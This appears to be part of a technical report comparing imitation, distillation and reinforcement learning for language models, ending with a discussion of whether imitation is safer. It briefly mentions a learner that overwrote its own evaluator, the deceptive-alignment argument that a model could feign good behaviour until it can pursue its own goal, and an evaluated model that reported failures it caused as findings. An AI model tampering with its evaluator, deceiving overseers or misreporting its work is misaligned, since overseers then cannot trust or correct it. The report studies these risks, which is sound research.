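Imitating the same teacher can outperform reinforcement from a verifier for one student and underperform it for another. *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher with two students. Every method in the table trained on the same number of the student's own attempts, and the scores are averages over six competition maths tests.

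| Training | 1.7B student | 4B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 52.4% |
| GRPO | 24.5% | 57.3% |
| On-policy distillation | 31.1% | 53.1% |
| Reward-aligned distillation | 39.1% | 59.8% |
| The same, simplified | 38.4% | 60.8% |
| Teacher | 65.2% | 65.2% |

Distillation beat GRPO by 6.6 points for the weaker student, and GRPO beat distillation by 4.2 points for the stronger one. One likely reason is that a weak student's attempts at a problem are often all wrong, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from, while the teacher can still score every token. A student that already solves half the problems gets plenty of signal from a checker, and many of its remaining differences from the teacher may be stylistic. The students also differ in size and previous training, so these two cases can't establish how strong a student must be before GRPO works better than distillation.

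The comparison matched the number of attempts but not the time. For the 1.7B student, GRPO took 5.1 hours and distillation took 14.3, the reverse of the pattern in the Qwen3 report. With the same time as distillation, GRPO could have run for nearly three times as long, which might have closed some of the gap.

Reward-aligned distillation uses the verifier's results to decide how the student should use the teacher's advice on each token. At each step, it makes a trial update towards the teacher, has the updated student attempt some problems, and uses the verifier's results to estimate which tokens' scores would help. It then undoes the trial update and makes the real one, giving each token a positive, zero or negative weight. A negative weight pushes the student away from the teacher's advice. In a separate test on four of the six benchmarks, the 1.7B student reached 32.7%, but only 6.4% when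 Chen and colleagues shuffled the weights among the tokens of each solution. The method's success therefore depends on identifying which pieces of advice help.

Neither student caught up with the teacher. The checker made the copy much better, but beating the demonstrator was still out of reach.

### Distillation as a form of reinforcement

On-policy distillation and reinforcement are closer than they look. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, show that the first is a special case of the second. On-policy distillation minimises the reverse KL divergence from the student π_θ to the teacher π_T, which is the same as maximising

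$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_T(y\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Now subtract log π_ref(y|x) from both terms, where π_ref is any other model. The difference doesn't change, but the expression becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

This is the reinforcement objective from the start of the report, with a penalty weight β of 1 and a reward of log(π_T/π_ref). A solution that the teacher is four times as likely to write as the reference model gets a reward of log 4, or about 1.4. A solution that the teacher is less likely to write than the reference model gets a negative reward.

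By the closed-form solution given there, the best policy is π_ref × π_T/π_ref, which is just π_T. So this kind of reinforcement leads back to the teacher, whichever reference model one picks. (Training usually credits each token only with its own ratio and ignores its effect on later tokens, so in practice it only approximates this objective.)

Yang and colleagues then multiply the reward by a factor λ. The best policy becomes

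$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_T(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\lambda-1}$$

With λ = 1, the student copies the teacher. With λ between 0 and 1, it ends up between the reference model and the teacher. With λ above 1, it continues past the teacher in the direction from the reference model to the teacher. Yang and colleagues call this reward extrapolation.

Suppose the reference model is the teacher before reinforcement, and reinforcement raised the teacher's success rate on some problem from 40% to 60%. If the problem has only one right and one wrong answer, the odds of being right went from 0.67 to 1.5, a factor of 2.25. With λ = 1.25, the student's odds are 1.5 × 2.25^0.25, or 1.84, and it is right 65% of the time. Extrapolation also extends harmful changes. If reinforcement had lowered the teacher's success rate on another problem from 60% to 50%,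 the student would be right only 47% of the time.

If the teacher is the ideal result of reinforcement with penalty weight β, then extrapolating by λ gives the policy that the same training would have produced with a penalty weight of β/λ. A λ of 1.25 is like having trained the teacher with a 20% lighter penalty. The extra accuracy therefore comes from the verifier that trained the teacher, even though the student's own training doesn't use it. Extrapolating also carries the usual risk of a light penalty, that the student exploits errors in the reward.

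### Students that pass their teachers

Yang and colleagues trained a copy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by GRPO on maths problems and used it to teach the original. In a separate experiment, they used a much stronger Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters as the teacher. Both experiments used the same training problems and the same four competition maths tests.

| Training of the 4B model | Average score |
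|---|---|
| None | 15.4 |
| SFT on the 30B teacher's solutions | 35.1 |
| On-policy distillation from the 30B teacher | 42.6 |
| The same, with extrapolation | 45.3 |
| GRPO, with no teacher | 46.0 |
| GRPO, 100 steps more | 46.9 |
| On-policy distillation from the GRPO-trained copy | 46.5 |
| The same, with extrapolation | 48.0 |

With a λ of 1.25, the extrapolated student of the GRPO-trained copy beat its teacher by two points. The student trained for 50 steps, while another 100 steps of GRPO improved the teacher by only 0.9 points. On programming tests, the teacher scored 61.2, its ordinary student 60.8 and its extrapolated student 62.1.

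A λ of 1.5 made the results worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student starts to exploit the reward by favoring tokens with a very large ratio of teacher probability to reference-model probability. For example, if the teacher gives a token a probability of 1% and the reference model gives it 0.001%, the ratio is 1,000. Before rescaling, extrapolation multiplies the teacher's probability for that token by 5.6 when λ is 1.25 and by 32 when λ is 1.5.

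The two-point gain is uncertain because Yang and colleagues compared several values of λ on the same tests they used to report the result, which tends to inflate the best score. A later study, *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), did not reproduce the gain using the same kind of student, teacher and training problems but a partly different set of tests. The teacher scored 50.4, the ordinary student 47.8 and the extrapolated student 47.9. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, extrapolation left the 4B student at 51.5%, slightly below its starting score.

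With the larger teacher, extrapolation improved the students' imitation, but none came close to the teacher's score of 59.7. Yang and colleagues don't emphasise that GRPO alone took the 4B model to 46.0, while the best student of the 30B teacher reached 45.3. A checker therefore helped this model about as much as a teacher that scored nearly 14 points above the GRPO result. The comparison did not match the compute used by the two methods, and distillation may well have needed less.

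The choice of reference model also matters when λ is not 1. Using the teacher before reinforcement as the reference isolates what reinforcement changed, whereas using the student mixes in all the other differences between a large model and a small one. Yang and colleagues found that the earlier teacher worked better in a test with a 1.7-billion-parameter student, though this requires access to that model and more computation. *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026) similarly pairs each teacher with its base model. When Chen and colleagues tried that method on their 4B student, its average on four maths tests rose from 47.3% to 53.1%, compared with 47.8% for ordinary distillation. Adding their own token weights brought the student to 59.6%, almost level with the teacher's 59.8%.

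### Borrowing a weak teacher's improvement

If what matters is the change that reinforcement made, the teacher need not be stronger than the student. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, train a small model by reinforcement, where attempts take little computation, and apply the resulting change to a larger one. The student's reward is

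$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y\mid x)}$$

where the two models are the small one after and before reinforcement. A KL penalty keeps the student near its own starting point.

Suppose reinforcement raised the small model's probability of checking its work at a particular point in a solution from 5% to 20%. The larger student already checks 30% of the time at that point. Copying the small model would lower the student's rate to 20%, while applying the small model's change to the student's own probabilities, with a penalty weight of 1, would raise it to about 67%.

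Their small model was the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek student, which reinforcement had improved from 28.5% to 51.3% on AIME 2024. Li and colleagues used the same pair in reverse.

| Student | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek student, 7B | 56.7% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5% | 77.6% |

The last two students were already better than the small model and still improved. When the 7B student learned from the small model by ordinary on-policy distillation, it fell to about 50%, close to its teacher's level.

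Each transfer took about four hours on eight GPUs, in addition to the time needed to train the small model. In Feng and colleagues' comparison, 1,500 steps of reinforcement took about 160 hours on 32 GPUs for the 1.5B model and about 320 hours for the 7B model. Training the small model and then transferring to the 7B model took roughly half as long as reinforcing the 7B model directly for the same number of steps, and led to higher accuracy. The time saved grows if several students can use the same small model.

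The borrowed reward is reliable only where the small model's change is meaningful. If the student writes text to which both small models assign very low probability, the ratio can be large without reflecting a meaningful change. Feng and colleagues found that a higher reward did not always mean higher accuracy, and that the best penalty weight varied between pairs of models. Training on the first 2,000 tokens of each solution gave an average of 48.8% on two years of AIME, compared with 45.6% for the first 6,000. They think the reward from the small models becomes less reliable later in a solution.

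Related methods use weak models in similar ways. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds the difference between a better and a worse small model to the student's base model. The result is a teacher that writes much like the student but has the new skill. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) considers a developer who wants to teach a stronger successor what older models have learned.

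These students outperform their teachers, but two of the three in the table already did before training. A fairer comparison is with the same student after its own reinforcement training. The results of that comparison are encouraging, though they come mostly from one family of models and one kind of task.

### How developers combine the two

Commercial developers rarely have to choose between imitation and reinforcement. Javaheri and colleagues describe DeepSeek's process for its R1 model as three cycles of imitation followed by reinforcement. After each cycle, the reinforced model writes better examples for the next round of imitation, which raises the level of performance that imitation can reach.

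A newer recipe uses reinforcement to train specialists and distillation to merge them:

1. The developer makes several copies of one model.
2. Each copy trains by reinforcement in one domain, such as maths or programming, with a verifier suited to that domain.
3. A fresh copy of the original model attempts problems from all the domains, and the specialist in each domain scores its tokens.

Yang and colleagues credit this use of distillation to the 2026 technical report on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash model. Lin and colleagues also cite the 2026 reports on GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 as examples of on-policy distillation in large models. The subtitle of the Nemotron-Cascade 2 report, which is listed in *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), includes the phrase "cascade RL and multi-domain on-policy distillation".

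One practical advantage is that separate teams can train the specialists at the same time, each with its own settings. The merged model might then be worse than the specialists in their own domains. Yang and colleagues measured this loss with their 4-billion-parameter model and two specialists:

| Model | Maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Specialist in that domain | 46.0 | 61.2 |
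| Merged by SFT on the specialists' solutions | 44.3 | 60.8 |
| Merged by on-policy distillation | 46.4 | 60.6 |
| The same, with extrapolation | 47.7 | 62.0 |

Distillation merged the two specialists with almost no loss, and extrapolation produced a single model that slightly outperformed each specialist in its own domain. However, merging two specialists that started from the same small model is an easy case, and developers of a commercial model may have to combine many more.

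Developers can also use the teacher and the verifier in the same update. Lin and colleagues use the verifier to determine whether a token should become more or less likely, and the teacher to determine by how much. If an attempt is correct, the student trains only on tokens to which the teacher gives a higher probability than the student does. If it is wrong, the student trains only on tokens to which the teacher gives a lower probability. This discards between 40% and 50% of the tokens, which ordinary distillation would have used to make steps in correct solutions less likely or steps in wrong ones more likely.

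The student's average score on six maths tests rose from 42.0% to 49.1% with this method, compared with 47.8% under ordinary on-policy distillation. When Lin and colleagues reversed the rule and trained on the discarded tokens instead, the student reached 44.6%. The teacher, a copy of the student trained with GRPO, scored 50.4%, so using the verifier brought the student closer to its teacher but did not make it better than the teacher.

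## Training where no demonstrator is good enough

Distillation needs a teacher that can already do the task. Nobody can write out the solution to an unsolved maths problem for a model to copy, and people can't reliably judge a million lines of code written by a model. Researchers simulate this situation by hiding answers they already have, training a model without them, and then using them to measure how well it did.

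### Verifiers trained on easier problems

People may still be able to supervise easier versions of the task. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* with MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. They treated levels 1 to 3 as problems people can solve and levels 4 and 5 as problems people can't. The learner imitated solutions that stronger models had written for the easy problems. A reward model learned to judge each step of a solution, also from easy problems only. For the hard problems, the researchers supplied only the questions.

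They hoped that skill at judging solutions would carry over to harder problems better than skill at writing them. A hard solution often consists of ordinary steps in an unfamiliar order, so a reward model that can detect a bad step in an easy solution may also detect one in a hard solution. They then used the reward model's scores for attempts at both easy and hard problems in reinforcement. The table gives the results for a 7-billion-parameter model.

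| Training | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on easy problems | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| SFT on all problems | 51.7% | 13.7% |
| SFT on easy problems, then reinforcement with their answer key | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| SFT on easy problems, then reinforcement on all problems with the reward model | 53.8% | 16.0% |

The last model solved 34.0% of the whole test. Sun and colleagues stress that this beat the best earlier model, which was trained on every level and solved 33.0%. But the reinforced model improved on the clone it started from almost entirely on easy problems. It solved 23 more of the roughly 238 easy problems and three more of the roughly 262 hard ones.

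It also isn't clear that scoring attempts at hard problems caused the improvement. Iterative DPO, another method the researchers tried, also reached 16.0% on hard problems using only attempts at easy ones, and it fell to 10.7% when it used attempts at both. The researchers also chose the best checkpoint using validation problems from all five levels, so the answers to some hard problems influenced the outcome.

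The evidence is stronger when the verifier is used only to choose among finished attempts. Sun and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter model and a verifier on introductory programming problems, then tested them on interview-level ones. The model's single attempts passed 3.3% of the time. When the verifier picked from 16 attempts, its choice passed 10.7% of the time. A model trained to imitate solutions at every level passed 5.0% of the time with one attempt. So a verifier trained on easy problems can recognise good answers to harder ones. It is less certain whether reinforcement can use this ability to produce much better performance on hard problems, and level 5 of MATH is not very far from level 3.

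### Supervisors weaker than the learner

Suppose instead that people can attempt the hard task but often get it wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small language models to play the part of these people. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained the larger model on correct labels to find its ceiling. Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

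$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

This is pure imitation, so a student that copied its supervisor perfectly would do no better than the supervisor. In practice, students nearly always beat their supervisors. A large model has already learned a lot about most tasks from its general training, so the labels mainly have to show it which task to do. The supervisor's mistakes also seem hard to copy. Larger students agreed with those mistakes less often than smaller ones did, although all were trained to reproduce the labels.

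The gain varied widely. On 22 language classification tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. With the weakest supervisor, they recovered only about a quarter. Burns and colleagues raised that to nearly 80% by adding a loss term that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the supervisor's labels. On chess puzzles, the weakest supervisors gave almost no benefit. Training in stages helped, with each model labelling examples for a slightly larger one.

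The worst results came from predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer. Students typically recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Training in stages didn't help. Burns and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, but predicting preferences is what a reward model has to do, so a developer who relied on weak supervisors would be training the learner against a poor verifier.

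Longer training also makes the student copy its teacher more closely, including the teacher's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that point requires correct labels, which the developer is assumed not to have.

Theoretical results are similar. The simplest case uses squared error. Suppose the student can represent the correct function, as well as any average of two functions it can represent. If it settles on the representable function closest to the supervisor's labels, its squared error is at most the supervisor's error minus the squared distance between student and supervisor. If the supervisor's error is 0.10 and the squared distance is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. If the student is flexible enough to match the supervisor exactly, the distance is zero and no improvement is guaranteed.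 *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends this kind of result to losses that compare whole output distributions. For classification, it finds that the supervisor must itself be accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right.

Superhuman tasks may be harder than the tasks in these experiments. The large models were trained on text by people who do the experimental tasks well, but no text shows superhuman performance. A future model may also predict human behavior so well that it can easily reproduce human mistakes. The weak-to-strong distillation methods of 2026, described in the previous section, don't resolve this uncertainty, because the change they transfer to the larger model came from reinforcement with a verifier.

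### Proofs that nobody could have demonstrated

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof checkers.

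No demonstrator could have supplied this proof, because nobody had one. Three months earlier, Claude had tried the problem and failed, but made progress on a related one. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros satisfy the hypothesis, and that Claude drew on decades of their work to raise this bound to 67.2%.

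The public evidence doesn't show how much reinforcement against a proof checker contributes to a model's mathematical ability. Anthropic calls the model behind the August result an unreleased research version of Claude. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduces a model that has also helped solve open maths problems, and attributes that model to combined work on pre-training, reinforcement and alignment. There seems to be no public experiment that removes one of these ingredients and measures how much mathematical ability is left.

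Other explanations are possible. A checker can help without training, by picking out the attempts that work. Alpöge contributed to the proof. A model that imitates its demonstrators can also surpass them if it works under different conditions, as the delivery-route example showed. No mathematician could write 17 million lines of Lean, so even a model that reasoned exactly like one might have got further.

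The proof shows that an exact checker can certify work far beyond what its supervisors could produce. But Lean checks only validity, so it accepts an unreadable proof as well as an elegant one. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", passed 250,000 pages.

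### Work without an exact checker

No verifier like Lean exists for planning an experiment or designing a chart. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, but every piece of work would still have had to be rejected or revised. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on those that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing.

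Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. On research tasks, the models also preferred their own output to better human work.

That preference would be a serious fault in a verifier. If a developer used such a model to score attempts, reinforcement would make the learner's usual output more common and could eliminate anything closer to the better human version. This is the reverse of the difficulty in mathematics, because good demonstrators exist and a good verifier doesn't. Training a model to imitate Epoch's employees would at least move it toward the better version.

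Freelance work gives a similar contrast. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compared AI agents' work with what paid professionals had produced for the same projects, in fields including architecture, animation and web design. The best agent, running Claude Fable 5, matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects. When the benchmark came out, the best agent's figure was 2.5%, so models are improving quickly at this work too, but from a much lower level.

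### Whether a copy is safer

Mathematicians can rely on a valid proof that nobody understands, but a plan for running a company can have side effects that no verifier checks. Some researchers therefore see the limit that a demonstrator's ability places on an imitator as a safety feature.

Paul Christiano sets out the appeal of imitation in Arbital's *Against mimicry*, a post from his blog on AI control. He imagines a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does that. It won't plot to take over the world unless the user would have done so in its place, and one can see this without analyzing the system in detail. Reinforcement offers no such assurance, since the learner described earlier that overwrote its own evaluator was not imitating anyone.

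Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend this view against six arguments that a highly advanced imitator of people could cause human extinction. The deceptive alignment argument, for example, is that a network might acquire a goal of its own and behave like a person only until it could pursue that goal. Their basic reply is that the target of training, however powerful the training is, is behaviour indistinguishable from a person's, and that this target is safe.

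This reply is convincing when the imitator is a near-perfect copy and the situation is familiar. But an imitator also has to predict what people would do in situations that no recording covers. Because people pursue goals, predicting their behavior there may require the imitator to work out how to achieve a goal, much as a planner would. A small error about what that goal is could then matter a lot.

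Christiano's own objection concerns imitators that can't match the demonstrator. Suppose a person stacks some blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but can knock them over exactly as the person does. The person never stacks slowly, so a robot that stacks slowly even occasionally has an infinite reverse KL divergence from the person. A robot that knocks the blocks over every time has a divergence of log 20, or 3.0. By this measure, which on-policy distillation also minimises, the best imitation is to fail every time. The user wants slow, successful stacking, which nobody demonstrated.

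The safety argument is also weaker, because an imitator that can't copy its user exactly might do things the user never would, including making mistakes a human wouldn't make. What it does depends on how the training trades one kind of mismatch against another.

Imitating a person can also be harder than solving the problem, as *Imitation and justification* points out. A calculator multiplies two large numbers easily, but a program that imitated someone doing it by hand would have to reproduce their slips. A faithful copy also keeps worse faults, such as a habit of hiding mistakes from the boss.

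Systems that imitate people also have to be competitive. If they are limited to what people can do, developers who want more will use something else. Christiano suggests letting the person work with AI tools and training the next system to imitate the two together. The demonstrator then improves each time the learner does, as with the search in AlphaGo Zero. This raises the limit on what the learner can do, but the recorded behaviour is no longer simply what a person would have done.

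His fallback is to use maximisation even when the aim is to imitate. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* compares one such scheme with a 2004 method by Abbeel and Ng. A classifier learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from that of every policy the learner has tried so far, and reinforcement then searches for a policy whose behaviour the classifier labels as the expert's. The robot could get credit for stacking slowly if the classifier checks whether the blocks stay up but not how long the stacking takes. But the classifier is a learned verifier, and the learner may find behaviour that it wrongly labels as the expert's.

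A developer could also train a model to predict which actions the supervisor would approve of, and use that model as the verifier. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, a recent reply to Christiano's work, objects that this fails on the most ambitious tasks. An AI system inventing new nanotechnology may consider ideas using concepts its supervisor has never heard of. A model of the supervisor's judgement can't evaluate those ideas, because the supervisor couldn't. When nobody can demonstrate a task well, it's often also true that few people can judge a plan for it, so relying on people to recognise good plans instead of demonstrating the task helps less than it seems to.

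### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor proposed a compromise between copying and maximising, summarised in *New paper* (2015) from MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked. The method starts with a distribution γ over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and chooses from it at random. With q = 1 it copies the person, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser limited to actions that a person might take.

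Keeping the top tenth makes each surviving action ten times as likely as before and removes the rest. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so for any harm with a non-negative cost c,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[c]\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c]$$

If a person would cause a disaster once in 10,000 attempts, a 0.1-quantiliser would do so at most once in 1,000, even if the utility function ranks disasters highest. Taylor proves that no other method gets more expected utility with the same guarantee.

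A KL penalty also keeps the learner near a reference model, but it allows much larger changes to rare behaviour. With the penalty weight β at 0.1 and scores of 0 or 1, the ideal policy given earlier can make a rare high-scoring action about 22,000 times as likely. Best-of-n selection is closer to quantilisation, since it makes no attempt more than n times as likely. The best-of-64 version of WebGPT that narrowly beat its demonstrators was therefore at most 64 times as likely as the clone to give any particular answer.

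The guarantee covers a single choice. If a system quantilises three successive decisions separately with q = 0.1, it can make a particular sequence 1,000 times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution, and MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where quantilisers do badly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the questions of where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would choose the acceptable risk. Lowering q seems to improve performance, but the risk grows until the system fails, possibly without warning. There is also no established way to train a quantiliser, which a discussion in Forethought's newsletter describes as an open problem.

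Quantilisation can beat the demonstrator. If a person solves a problem on 60% of attempts, a 0.5-quantiliser with an accurate verifier solves it every time. But the same factor, 1/q, limits both harm and improvement. If a person would find a particular proof once in 10²⁰ attempts, a 0.1-quantiliser finds it at most once in 10¹⁹. It would need a q of about 10⁻²⁰ to find the proof reliably, and the bound on harm would then rule out almost nothing.
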